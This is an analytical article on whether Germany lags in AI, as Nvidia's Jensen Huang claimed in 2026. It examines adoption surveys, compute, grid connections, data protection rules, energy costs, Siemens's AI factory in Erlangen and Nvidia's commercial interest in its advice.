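German businesses are ahead of the EU average in using AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks companies with at least ten employees whether they use any of several AI technologies, such as software that analyses text or generates images. In 2024, almost 20% of German companies did, compared with 13.5% across the EU, about 10% in France and almost 28% in Denmark, which had the highest share. In 2025, the German share rose to about a quarter and the EU average to 20%.

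Surveys by business groups show higher AI use. The digital association Bitkom found in 2025 that 36% of German companies with 20 or more employees used AI, up from 20% a year earlier. Larger companies adopt AI more often, so leaving out those with 10 to 19 employees raises the share. Companies that answer its survey may also be keener on technology than those that don't.

No equally good comparison exists with the United States. The US Census Bureau's figure for mid-2025, about 9% of American businesses using AI, is far below Germany's, but the bureau included companies with a handful of employees and asked only about AI used to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. In Eurostat's survey, a German company could count as a user because its marketing department generates pictures with AI. Eurostat's survey also does not cover China, or Britain since it left the EU.

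All of these surveys count users but provide little information about how much they use AI. A company where one office has a chatbot subscription counts the same as one that runs its production line with AI. Huang was asking for the second kind of use, which German companies seem to find difficult. Abolhassan said that building an industrial application from a general model is not so simple, and that Mittelstand companies need advice. Bernhard reported that the Industrial AI Cloud offers them 40 models to start from. Germany does fairly well on the share of companies that have started using AI, but the evidence on how far they have got is weak.

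### Research and talent

Huang himself praised German science and mathematics, with some reason. Latent diffusion, one of the most influential methods for generating images, came largely from a research group in Heidelberg and Munich. Several of the method's inventors later founded Black Forest Labs.

Figures on AI talent are harder to find for Germany than for the leading countries. The United States has the most AI researchers and developers, according to Stanford HAI, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. But the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. That should make it easier for German universities and companies to keep people or win them back, if they can offer attractive jobs.

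German researchers are also comparatively well equipped. JUPITER has more than twice as many AI chips as Nvidia announced for the first stage of the Industrial AI Cloud. A second research supercomputer, Blue Lion near Munich, was due to start in the second half of 2026 with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to the company. Worldwide, by contrast, private companies own about 80% of AI computing capacity, Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025.

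Germany has fewer AI specialists than the United States, partly because its population is smaller. These figures don't show that the quality of its research is "far behind", and the record of latent diffusion is evidence against that claim. Germany falls behind after the research stage, when very large models and the chips to train them need funding.

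## Whether overthinking explains the gap

Huang tentatively attributed the gap to Europeans overthinking everything. Overthinking probably slows German companies and authorities somewhat, but it explains little of the largest gaps. Companies in Germany have adopted AI quickly by European standards. The country is furthest behind in compute and leading AI models, which require electricity, capital and customers as well as quick decisions.

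A company or authority overthinks when it could act and knows enough to decide, but keeps deliberating. A company that has no power connection, or nobody who can set up an AI system, is delayed for a different reason, and encouragement will not help it much. Huang did not specify whom he meant. He may have meant companies that put off using AI out of caution, authorities that take years to decide on data centres, or legislators whose rules on data and AI slow everyone down.

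### Caution inside companies

A cautious company can fall behind without rejecting AI. While its managers wait for clearer evidence, nobody cleans up its data or trains its staff, and a competitor that started earlier is already learning from its mistakes. This can then delay infrastructure too, because operators build data centres only if they expect customers.

The adoption figures do not suggest that companies are stuck at this stage. Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026) reports that 41% of companies with 20 or more employees used AI in early 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) gives a share of 57% by September. In early 2025, another 40% of companies were planning or discussing the use of AI. If the new users of the following year came mainly from that group, more than half of it started using AI within twelve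 months.

Nine in ten companies think they are only at the beginning of their use of AI. Schäfer reports in *Bitkom-Umfrage*, a ComputerBase article on the September survey, that customer enquiries are the most common use, at 72%, compared with 22% for production. Only 11% of the companies that use AI have AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, while 31% are considering them.

The early 2026 survey's question about obstacles comes closest to testing Huang's explanation. It covered digitalisation in general, and the 604 companies could choose several answers.

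| Obstacle | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Data protection requirements | 77% |
| Shortage of skilled workers | 70% |
| Lack of time | 66% |
| Technical security requirements | 61% |
| Lack of money | 48% |
| Lack of marketable solutions | 43% |
| Lengthy decision processes | 40% |
| Too little willingness to take risks | 37% |
| Uncertainty about the economic benefit | 13% |

Of the obstacles companies named, lengthy decisions and too little willingness to take risks come closest to overthinking. Between 40% and 77% of companies named at least one of the two, depending on how far the groups overlap. That is a large share, but data protection, skills and time all came up more often. Complaints about lengthy decisions have persisted and may be growing. The share of companies making them ranged from 24% to 41% across the three survey rounds Bitkom compares (2022, 2024 and 2026).

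The survey may understate the problem, because Bitkom interviewed managing directors and board members, who have some reason to blame regulators before themselves. They were harsher about the country as a whole, with 78% agreeing that the crisis of the German economy is also a crisis of hesitant digitalisation. This is probably the best evidence for Huang's view, though it is only an opinion.

Companies that do not use AI mostly give a different reason. Schäfer reports that 85% of them lack technical know-how, 66% see legal obstacles and 63% find the costs hard to calculate. Only 30% see no suitable use for AI. Huang's advice to start has some merit here, since people acquire know-how partly by trying things out. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, also thinks the barriers to starting with AI are extremely low.

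That is true of an office chatbot but less so of a production line. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argues in a position paper that companies need structured processes and working data management before they can use AI, and that these take know-how, time and money. A machine maker with 30 years of maintenance records on paper has to do this work first, even if its managers are decisive.

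### Permits and grid connections

A developer needs land, a building permit and a grid connection before a data centre can operate. A delay in getting any of these holds up the whole project, and the investor can take the money elsewhere. According to the German government's data centre strategy, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), investment is moving towards places with cheap energy, plenty of renewable power and short permit procedures, such as Scandinavia, the United Arab Emirates and parts of the United States.

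The government's strategy lists scarce grid capacity and long connection times among Germany's weaknesses. The Frankfurt area, which has more than a third of the country's data centre capacity, is running short of land and power connections. The industry also finds permit procedures too long, too complicated and too different from place to place. Municipalities have a large say in them, and many procedures do not suit very large sites.

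Jendrischik (2026), in *Rheinisches Revier*, reported that businesses in the Rhenish lignite mining area west of Cologne wait up to 15 years for a grid connection. Six months earlier, the government had named the same area in its strategy as a favourable location in terms of the grid. Both claims may be right, because coal power stations need strong long-distance lines, while most businesses connect to the regional network.

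Fifteen years is a worst case, and the figure applies to businesses of all kinds. The energy think tank Ember put the average wait for data centres in Europe's established hubs, including Frankfurt, at seven to ten years in 2025. The United States has queues too. In 2024, the utility Dominion Energy warned developers of the biggest sites in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, that they might wait up to seven years. But American developers can more easily move to another state with spare power.

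In his Berlin keynote, Huang presented a ready-made computing module that cuts data centre setup from months to days, ABC News reported. This speeds up the part of the work that was already fairly quick. Telekom opened its Munich site quickly in an existing building, which suggests that German companies can move fast once they have a building and electricity.

Deliberation is only one cause of the queues. Grid operators have to build substations and lines, and large transformers take years to arrive. Some companies also reserve capacity they do not use, which blocks the next applicant. GDA, the German data centre association, notes that the Federal Network Agency has already pointed to a widening gap between available connections and demand.

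Politics has made some of the shortage worse. SuedLink, a power line that will carry wind power from northern to southern Germany, fits Huang's argument. Its planners originally wanted to finish in 2022 and now aim for the end of 2028. After protests along the route, lawmakers decided in 2015 to put such lines mostly underground. The decision won some public acceptance, but the planners had to start again, which delayed the project by several years.

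A bill the government presented in September 2026 would change how grid operators allocate connections, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz regelt Vergabe von Netzanschlüssen neu* (2026). Operators could take back capacity that a customer has left unused for five years, up from three in the first draft. In its comments on the cabinet's version, Bitkom (2026) welcomed the longer period and the added condition that the customer must be unlikely ever to need the capacity. These changes protect companies that already have a connection, but a company in the queue may have to wait two years longer for unused capacity. Jendrischik points out that the bill sets no deadline for connecting anyone.

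The industry wants the law to speed up permits. Bitkom's *Rechenzentren schneller bauen. Digitale Souveränität stärken* (2026) proposes declaring by law that data centres that count as critical infrastructure are in the "overriding public interest" until the end of 2030. Authorities would have to give such a project great weight when it conflicts with other interests, such as nature conservation. Telecommunications networks already have this status. The proposal covers sites of 3.5 megawatts or more, along with their grid connections and backup power.

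### Rules on data and AI

Data protection law can delay an AI project before development starts. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis and a defined purpose to use personal data. If the risks to people are high, it must also assess them in advance. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover, so a manager who gets an uncertain answer from the legal department may well drop the idea.

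Six out of ten companies say data protection has stopped innovations, according to Bitkom's *Datenschutz stoppt Innovationen in 6 von 10 Unternehmen* (2026). Four out of ten say they have given up plans repeatedly or often, and almost half say they cannot use innovations available abroad. Among companies that already use AI, 66% name data protection as an obstacle and 56% name legal uncertainty, Schäfer reports. In a survey by DIHK (2026), about 60% of companies named legal uncertainty as a difficulty in using data, and about half named technical obstacles.

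Bitkom published its figures while campaigning for looser rules. The number of stopped projects is also a poor measure of harm to the economy, since data protection law exists partly to stop projects. Bitkom counts a company as having lost an innovation even if the project it abandoned was a plan to score employees on their private messages.

However, research based on behaviour rather than opinion does find that regulation has done harm. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, examined millions of apps in Google's app store and found that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps off the market and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. These were mostly consumer apps, which often depend on personal data. Readings from a milling machine usually fall outside the GDPR unless they reveal something about the person operating it, so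 the rules should matter less for physical AI.

EU rules are also a weak explanation for differences within the EU. Denmark and Germany have the same GDPR as countries where far fewer companies use AI. How a country applies the rules may still matter. Germany has a separate data protection authority in every federal state, so companies can get different answers in different states.

Some European rules make data easier to use. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the users of connected machines a right to the data those machines produce. A factory owner can therefore demand data that a machine's manufacturer used to keep to itself.

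The Works Constitution Act also requires German employers to get the agreement of the works council, the employees' elected representatives, before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. Since 2021 the council has been able to bring in an outside expert when it has to assess AI. The purpose is to prevent employers from using shift-planning or quality-control tools to watch workers.

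Negotiations take time, but the right of consultation has limits. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg allowed an employer to let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the works council's agreement, because the employer could not see what they typed. Schäfer's article does not list works councils among the obstacles, whereas 42% of companies using AI name a lack of acceptance among employees. In a Bitkom survey of 550 workers (2026), about half rejected AI at work. Consultation may therefore delay a system but still lead more people to use it.

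The EU's AI Act is meant to protect people's safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices and imposes duties such as documentation and human oversight on "high-risk" uses, for example software that screens job applicants. Many ordinary uses carry few duties or none. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026.

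In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk duties, in some cases until August 2028, and loosen parts of the GDPR. A year later Bitkom was still demanding that the package allow more innovation with data.

The AI Act cannot have caused much of Germany's lag, because the United States was far ahead in compute and models before any of the Act's duties applied. Companies may have held back in anticipation, but that effect would be hard to separate from their worries about the GDPR, which is much older.

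The public also supports caution. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that 92% of Germans want an emergency off switch for all AI systems and almost half fear that AI could wipe out humanity. A majority still see AI more as an opportunity than a risk. A government that ignored these concerns to save time could lose the public acceptance it needs to build and use AI.

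### Energy

Huang himself had given a different explanation at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when he told Europeans that "you have to get serious about increasing your energy supply", according to Invezz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes big call on Europe*. That explanation fits awkwardly with the advice to stop thinking and start, because a country needs years to plan and build power stations and lines, even if a company can try out a language model this week.

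The two statements are compatible if governments have spent too long thinking about energy. SuedLink would support that reading. But the advice would then apply mainly to ministries and grid operators, which have to plan carefully because mistakes in a power network are expensive to correct.

Invezz reports that Europe's share of the world's data centre capacity fell from 25% in 2015 to 15% in 2024 and that its energy costs are nearly twice those of the United States. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, put electricity prices for EU companies at two to three times the US level. Germany's prices, including grid fees, are in the top third internationally, according to the government's data centre strategy.

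The price of electricity probably matters less than its availability, because an operator could survive expensive power but earns nothing without a grid connection. After its expansion, Telekom's Munich site will have cost about €1.25 billion and will have 20 megawatts of power. At full load all year, it would consume about 175 million kilowatt-hours. That would cost about €26 million a year at an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and €13 million at half that price. Writing off the investment over five years costs €250 million a year, so paying double for power adds only about 5% to the combined annual cost.

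The difference is still large enough that companies are asking for help. According to a legal opinion that Bitkom commissioned, EU law allows Germany to include data centres in its relief for energy-intensive industries, as Euro Security's *Bitkom* (2026) reported in March. Bitkom warned that operators might move abroad without this relief.

The government is also loosening its demands on operators. A 2023 energy efficiency law requires larger data centres to limit their energy use, supply some of their waste heat to others and switch to renewable power. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026), a June 2026 bill would give them more time, and the opposition called it a step backwards. Four days after Merz and Huang met on stage, the digital rights site netzpolitik.org published *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*,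 in which Burtscher (2026) accused the government of giving in to the big technology companies.

Burtscher has a point about the grid, because wasteful data centres would make scarce electricity scarcer. German data centres already use about 21 terawatt-hours a year, or 4% of the country's electricity. The government wants to at least double their capacity by 2030 and at least quadruple the part used for AI and high-performance computing. Waste-heat rules are harder to justify. An operator can supply heat only if a nearby heating network will take it, so a strict requirement can exclude a site that has plenty of power.

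### Capital, markets and talent

German AI companies attract much less private investment than American ones partly because Germany pays most pensions directly out of current contributions. It therefore lacks the large pension funds that supply much of the money for American venture capital. Investors may also be more cautious in Germany, but even bolder investors could not finance a leading AI model with smaller funds.

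European start-ups also find it harder to grow. A company in Munich that wants to sell across the EU has to deal with different languages, tax systems and company laws. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers inside Europe are equivalent to a tariff of about 45% on goods and 110% on services. These figures are probably too high, because the IMF inferred them from how little European countries trade with each other, which also depends on habit and taste. Draghi's report found that close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

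Emigration looks like a weaker explanation than it once did, since far fewer AI specialists now move to the United States. But good researchers can stay in Germany and still depend on foreign money. For example, the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz led the first funding round for Black Forest Labs.

### Compute as the bottleneck

The lack of compute, which zu Fürstenberg calls the "big bottleneck", most directly explains why Germany has no leading AI models, because a developer without enough chips cannot train one, however quickly it decides. The AI companies she invests in would benefit if governments helped pay for more data centres, but developers do need the chips to compete with OpenAI or Google.

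However, the lack of compute is a circular explanation for the whole gap, because it is a large part of what Huang was complaining about. Scarce grid connections are one likely cause of the shortage. Another is doubt about demand, which Telekom's potential backers kept raising. Caution can add to the shortage, because operators have less reason to build if Mittelstand companies hesitate to use AI in production. Companies that later want compute in Germany then find little of it. But the Munich site sold out within its first year, so by late 2026 the operators and their backers may have been more hesitant than the customers.

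## What Huang urged and what Nvidia would gain

Across his appearances, including one in Berlin, Huang urged Germans to start now, use AI throughout the economy, combine it with what German manufacturers already know, and build data centres faster. Most of this advice is sensible for a country with good machines and little computing power, and nearly all of it would also help Nvidia sell chips.

### The advice

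Huang gave engineering firms and operators of AI data centres the same encouragement to start now, but the operators take a much larger risk. An engineering firm can try a chatbot for a monthly fee and cancel if it disappoints. A data centre operator has much better reasons to think first, because it spends hundreds of millions of euros before the first customer pays.

At GTC Berlin, Nvidia argued that Europe must produce AI as well as consume it, according to Tsai's *Nvidia DSX POD challenges traditional AI data center construction* (2026). That sounds ambitious for Germany, which has no leading general model, so Huang recommends open models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can use and change them. He has long argued that Europe should catch up this way because open models can be cheaper and easier to adapt to different languages and needs, according to IT之家's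 *黄仁勋又出手了，英伟达拟再砸20亿美元加码欧洲AI* (2026). A machine maker could train such a model further on its own records and run it on its own computers for far less than OpenAI spends.

Developing an open model also takes less compute than might be expected from how far Germany trails OpenAI. IT之家 reported that Mistral trained its latest model on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Even if each chip contains two GPUs, the total of 8,000 is below the 10,000 GPUs that Nvidia announced for the Industrial AI Cloud, though some of those are better suited to simulation than to training large models.

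Huang's strongest advice is to build on manufacturing knowledge. German companies already have records, such as 30 years of data on how a particular press wears out, that an American AI company cannot get as easily as it can buy more chips.

### How physical AI would learn from a factory

A robot that loads metal parts into a milling machine shows how physical AI would use this knowledge. An ordinary industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, so it fails if a part lies at an unexpected angle. A robot with a physical AI model looks at the part and works out the movement itself. Its developers would proceed roughly like this:

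1. **They collect data.** The manufacturer records camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the forces on its gripper and the faults that occur.
2. **They build a digital twin.** This is a computer model of the machine or the whole plant. Engineers start from the design drawings and adjust the model until it behaves like the recorded data.
3. **They create practice material.** In the twin, engineers vary the lighting, the position of the parts and the friction thousands of times. A real factory produces too few faults to learn from, and a robot that practises on real equipment can break it.
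4. **They train the model.** The robot attempts the task in the simulation again and again, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful movements more likely.
5. **They test it.** The model has to work in the twin first, then on a real robot under supervision.
6. **They correct the twin.** Mistakes on the factory floor reveal where the simulation was wrong, and the developers train the model again.

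The last two steps can take a long time. Simulators model rigid parts well but are worse at cables, cloth and oily surfaces, so a robot that succeeds in the twin may still drop the part in the factory.

Large carmakers already do some of this. BMW's planners use digital twins of its plants to improve layouts and to develop robots and camera systems before installing them, according to Digitalisation World's *NVIDIA builds Industrial AI Cloud*. Mercedes-Benz designs assembly lines virtually. BMW and Siemens also found that simulations of the airflow around whole cars ran 30 times faster on Nvidia's chips. This reduces computing time, but the time needed to develop a car will fall by much less.

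Robots that use such models are arriving more slowly than the simulations. Agile Robots, a German company in which Nvidia plans to invest, presented a humanoid robot at GTC Berlin for other developers to build on. The robot should become available in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026).

### The Siemens plant in Erlangen

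The most concrete German example is Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, Bavaria, where about 1,000 people make drives and frequency converters, the devices that control electric motors. In January 2026 Siemens and Nvidia announced that they would build the world's first fully AI-powered manufacturing sites. They have since developed tools for this in Erlangen and tested them in live production. Siemens presented the results in a press release on 20 October, the second day of the Berlin summit.

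One tool helps engineers prepare to inspect new circuit boards. Cameras check every board for faults, using software trained to recognize a correct board. Engineers used to wait for physical prototypes, train the software on them and set up the inspection equipment by hand, which took several weeks. Now an AI model generates photorealistic images of the board from its digital twin, so engineers can train the software before a prototype exists. Siemens says that preparing production virtually can reduce engineering effort by up to 85% and time to market by up to 40%.

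If preparation takes engineers 100 hours, the tool would save at most 85 of them. But Siemens still has to obtain components, build the boards and test them, so customers do not get the product 85% sooner.

The other tool plans production. Planners previously relied on experience to weigh capacity, materials and delivery dates. Now, when new orders arrive, an AI agent generates several plans and shows the planners how each would affect the plant's targets. The team then tests them in a digital twin of the whole factory before changing the real one. Siemens says this can cut costs by up to 20%.

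Siemens produced all these figures itself and compared the results only with its own earlier way of working. It did not publish how many products it examined, the original hours or costs, or how it measured the change. "Up to" means the best case, which could be a single circuit board. The 20% is the weaker of the two main claims because Siemens does not specify which costs would fall and says only that the planning "can enable" the saving. The day before the press release, EconoTimes' *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%* (2026) still described the company as testing the tools.

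Siemens also has a reason to be optimistic, since it sells the software and automation technology that other factories would need in order to copy Erlangen. The plant receives around 3,000 customer visits a year. Cedrik Neike, the board member responsible for this business, said that factories are 30 to 40% automated now and could reach 70 to 80%. That forecast depends heavily on what counts as automated.

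Erlangen is an unusual factory too. Siemens has tested digital manufacturing there for more than a decade, already uses more than 100 AI algorithms in the plant and is investing €500 million in transforming it. Neike says productivity there rises 7% a year, so some of the savings might have come without the new tools. A less advanced factory would have more waste to remove, but it would first have to build a digital twin. The 85% is believable for one slow step in a well-prepared plant, but it is no guide to what AI would save a typical German manufacturer.

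The project does support Huang's advice in another way. The joint team developed the first tools in less than ten months, which is quick for factory equipment. Siemens could move that fast because it had spent years on the groundwork.

### A data centre in a container

In his keynote Huang also offered a way to build data centres faster. ABC News misspelled the product's name as "Vera Rubin DSK Pod". NVIDIA's blog uses "DSX" for its data centre designs, and *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) calls the new product DSX POD.

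The pod is a reference design, which Nvidia draws up and other manufacturers build. Workers assemble the computers in a factory and put them in modular containers, rather than installing everything on site. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026), a pod holds seven Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and their networking, cooling and electrical equipment. Each rack has 72 GPUs, so a pod has 504. An operator would need about 20 pods to match the 10,000 GPUs of the Industrial AI Cloud's first stage.

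The manufacturer connects and tests all this before delivery. 郑's *英伟达推出DSX POD，缩短数据中心部署时间* (2026) reports that Huang said this would cut the time from the start of deployment until the chips produce output from six months to as little as 14 days. Deliveries should begin in early 2027, so no customer had confirmed the 14-day figure when Huang announced it. Manufacturers and equipment suppliers have already signed up, according to LeMagIT's *DSX Pod* (2026).

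The 14 days apply only to a prepared site. Racks of this type draw well over 100 kilowatts each, so a pod needs roughly a megawatt or more, about as much as 2,500 German households use on average. A container does not shorten the wait for land, a permit or a grid connection, and the operator still needs a way to remove the heat.

Pods would save little time at a new site in Frankfurt. If the operator waits seven years for a grid connection and then takes six months to install the computers, the project takes 90 months. A pod would shorten that by 6%, to about 84 and a half months. An operator who installs ordinary racks during the last months of the wait would save no time by switching to pods, because the grid connection determines the opening date.

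Pods would help much more at places that already have power, such as a closed factory or an older data centre with spare capacity. They might also reassure investors in Germany, who have held back because of worries about demand. An operator could start with a few pods and order more when customers appear, instead of filling a large building at once.

Patrizio reports that Huang also presented OpenShell, open-source software that monitors AI agents from outside and blocks actions that break a company's rules, and that Nvidia offers a design for it based on its own hardware.

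### The money for Europe

Nvidia is investing in Europe as well as selling to it, but reports differ on whether it has already invested roughly $10 billion or only promised to. Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) calls the sum a "pledge", and Stanciuc calls it a commitment. According to ABC News, Huang said in his keynote that Nvidia had invested $10 billion in European start-ups and partners in the past year.

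The total combines the $8 billion that Huang said in Paris Nvidia had already invested with the $2 billion of new deals he announced during the tour, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*. By the keynote, he was counting both as invested. Some of the $8 billion may also be in deals that Nvidia has not fully paid for, since companies often count money as "invested" once they sign a deal.

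The German stakes belong to the newer part. On 20 October Nvidia still only intended to invest in the four start-ups, according to Stanciuc, and EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026) likewise described the investments as planned. 张 noted that Nvidia did not disclose the amounts. The four companies do quite different things:

| Company | Business | Likely need for Nvidia's chips |
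|---|---|---|
| Agile Robots | AI robots for manufacturing, logistics and healthcare | High, for training and simulation |
| Avelios Medical | Hospital management software with AI | Moderate, mainly for running models |
| Mirelo | AI models that generate video and audio | High, for training and running models |
| Reflex Aerospace | Design and construction of satellites | Probably low |

The last column is an estimate from the type of business.

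Huang's figure of nearly $1 billion for Germany over the previous year would be about an eighth of the $8 billion for Europe. Germany produces about a sixth of Europe's output, so Nvidia's investment there is somewhat low for the size of its economy. That fits his view that Germany is behind, though a few large deals elsewhere could also explain it.

These sums are large for a start-up but small for Nvidia, which earns $10 billion in about two weeks at its latest rate of profit. In February 2026 it put three times that much into OpenAI alone, according to *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week* (Dina, 2026).

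### What Nvidia would earn

Nvidia can profit from investing in a start-up even before its stake gains value. Suppose it invests $100 million in a company that spends $40 million of the money on Nvidia's chips. At a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia earns about $30 million in gross profit and still owns the stake. A start-up usually rents the chips from a data centre, so the money reaches Nvidia indirectly, through the data centre's chip purchases. Agile Robots, for example, is a customer of the Industrial AI Cloud, and Telekom has to buy more of Nvidia's chips when such customers need more computing power.

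Mistral is a larger example of the same arrangement. Nvidia has invested in the company and supplies the chips for its data centres, IT之家 reported. Nvidia has promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars around the world to spread AI faster and raise demand for its products. None of this is secret or improper, and Mistral gets capital and chips it needs. But an investor that also supplies the chips has less reason than other investors to ask whether they will earn back their cost.

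Nvidia would earn money from almost every step Huang urged. It sells chips for training models, simulating factories and controlling the finished robots, as well as software for building digital twins. In Erlangen, Siemens uses Nvidia's Cosmos models to generate the training images, Nvidia's Omniverse software to simulate production plans and another Nvidia design for the planning agent. Nvidia also benefits from open models, because customers who run their own models need chips.

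Bitkom expects Germany's capacity for AI and high-performance computing to grow by about 1.5 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030. 华尔街见闻 reported in September 2026 that Citi thinks Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt could rise from $18 billion to $40 billion. At those rates, Nvidia would take in roughly $27 billion to $60 billion over five years if it supplied all the new capacity. The true figure is probably lower, because some operators will buy from competitors. Even the upper estimate is only about half of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

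Germany alone hardly matters to Nvidia's results. Nvidia gains more if Huang persuades many governments and companies at once, and Basu described him as "crisscrossing Europe with a multibillion-dollar checkbook". Nvidia already benefits when a German company rents GPUs in Virginia, because an American cloud provider has bought them. But Google and Amazon could move more of their customers to their own AI chips. Data centres owned by Telekom, Mistral or the Schwarz Group give Nvidia buyers that don't design their own chips. Countries may also buy more chips in total if each has its own national data centre than if they share.

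### The same warning elsewhere

Huang had told other places before Germany that they were behind or might lose. In Copenhagen in October 2024, he said that the EU was far behind the United States and China in AI investment and that it "has to accelerate the progress in AI", according to *EU lags US and China in AI investments, Nvidia CEO says* (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024). He was there to launch Gefion, a Danish supercomputer with 1,528 GPUs that Nvidia had built with the Novo Nordisk Foundation and a state investment fund.

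In London on 9 June 2025, Huang said that Britain lacked the computing infrastructure to make full use of its AI research, according to Cyprus Mail. In Paris the same week, he announced plans for 20 AI factories in Europe and a project with Mistral that would use 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Dion Harris, who manages Nvidia's AI factory business, said that infrastructure was the only thing Europe was missing and that every company needed to build an AI factory, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia outlines EU AI expansion, ecosystem, sovereign models*. Harris has a commercial interest in this claim, which leaves out Europe's shortage of venture capital and its divided market.

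Huang's warning to the United States was different, because the country was ahead. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*. He complained that American states might introduce 50 new regulations, while Beijing was subsidising electricity for companies that used Chinese chips. A few hours later he issued a milder statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America". The week before, he had said that the United States was "well ahead" but could lose.

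Nvidia had a lot at stake in that argument too. The Trump administration was still blocking sales of its most advanced chips to China, a market Huang valued at $50 billion. A government that feared losing to China might spare AI companies new rules and help them build data centres. It might also accept Huang's view that American companies should be able to sell to Chinese developers, but it could just as well decide to tighten the ban.

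Huang gave a different reason in each country: investment in Denmark, infrastructure in Britain, regulation and energy in the United States, and the habit of overthinking in Germany. His remedy nearly always involved more computing or fewer restrictions on it. He also praises countries, often for the same thing. In Paris in 2025 he was pleased that Europe had "awakened to the importance of AI factories".

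This pattern makes his warning weak evidence by itself, because a warning given almost everywhere is weak evidence about any one country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would warn a country with a probability of 90% if it were behind and 80% if it were not. Someone who thought the country had an even chance of being behind should then raise that probability only to about 53% after hearing him.

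Huang's message varies somewhat by country, however. He told Americans that they might lose their lead and Germans that they were already far behind, which is an accurate distinction for compute and leading models. The EU was investing much less than the United States in 2024. Huang also knows more about the subject than most of his critics, because Nvidia can see which countries order its chips and how many. He clearly overstated his point only in the American case, and he corrected it the same day.

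The evidence that Germany lacks compute comes mainly from researchers and Bitkom, so it does not depend on Huang. His commercial interest gives more reason to doubt his advice than to doubt his description of the gap. If a German operator builds a data centre too early and customers do not come, the operator bears the loss after Nvidia has already sold the chips. Huang can therefore recommend speed at little risk to Nvidia. A manufacturer that tries physical AI on one production line takes less risk than the operator, because it can compare the savings with its costs before buying more.

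## How Germany responded

On stage with Huang at the Invest in Germany Summit on 19 October, Merz said his government was fully committed to making Germany "one of the most advanced places in the world" for working with AI and building it into industry, Stanciuc reported. He added that he meant the whole world, not just the European Union. In his reported remarks, he did not directly accept or dispute Huang's warning.

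Merz was slightly more modest than in June 2025, when he stressed Germany's "claim to leadership" in AI after meeting Huang, according to heise online. By promising that Germany would become a leader, he partly admitted that it wasn't one yet. In his opening speech, he told investors that Germany was a reliable partner and "ready to grow faster", as quoted in Walsroder Zeitung's *Investitionsgipfel in Berlin* (2026). His emphasis on readiness in effect softened Huang's warning about delay.

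Merz came closest to agreeing with Huang when he told Mittelstand companies, "Please open your doors for AI to make use of your data." He probably would not have asked if most of them had already done so, and the request resembles Huang's advice to get going. But it puts the burden on companies, which do not control many of the longest delays, such as those for permits and grid connections. Merz also described the data as "already available", which is optimistic because some companies still keep their records on paper.

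Economics minister Katherina Reiche had sounded more confident in July, when she gave Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of government, business, researchers and trade groups, a new focus on AI. According to *Reiche* (2026), an article on the portal deutschland.de, she saw Germany on its way to becoming a champion of industrial AI and wanted AI to be a standard part of industrial work by 2030. Companies were still far from that goal in Bitkom's September survey, in which 57% used AI and 22% named production as a use. If the 22% refers to the companies that use AI, about one company in eight had AI in production. The share among manufacturers should be higher, because Bitkom also surveyed service companies.

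### The change in the headlines

Coverage of the government improved once it had something to announce. On Monday, Euronews reported Huang's warning that Germany was falling behind. A day later, Euronews' *Investment summit* (2026) described the partnership with Nvidia and new investment from Amazon as successes "despite early negative headlines". The outlet's French edition called Germany "not so far behind", and its Spanish edition denied that Germany was being left behind. Two ministries and Nvidia had signed a statement of intent in the meantime, but this cannot have changed Germany's share of the world's compute overnight.

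German technology journalists were more careful. ComputerBase wrote that Germany wanted to "aufschließen" (close the gap) to the world's leaders in industrial AI, which assumes that Germany was behind. According to ComputerBase, the mood after the more than 150 sessions of GTC Berlin was that Europe was doing very well and only needed to become a little more "crazy and open". This is a friendlier version of Huang's complaint about overthinking, but Nvidia and its partners ran the sessions, so it is not a very independent opinion.

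### The joint declaration of intent

The business newspaper Handelsblatt reported the plan for the agreement with Nvidia on 15 October, four days before Huang's remark made news in Germany, so the agreement was not a reply to the warning. On the morning of 19 October, *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* appeared on deutschland.de about an hour before Euronews published its first article on the remark.

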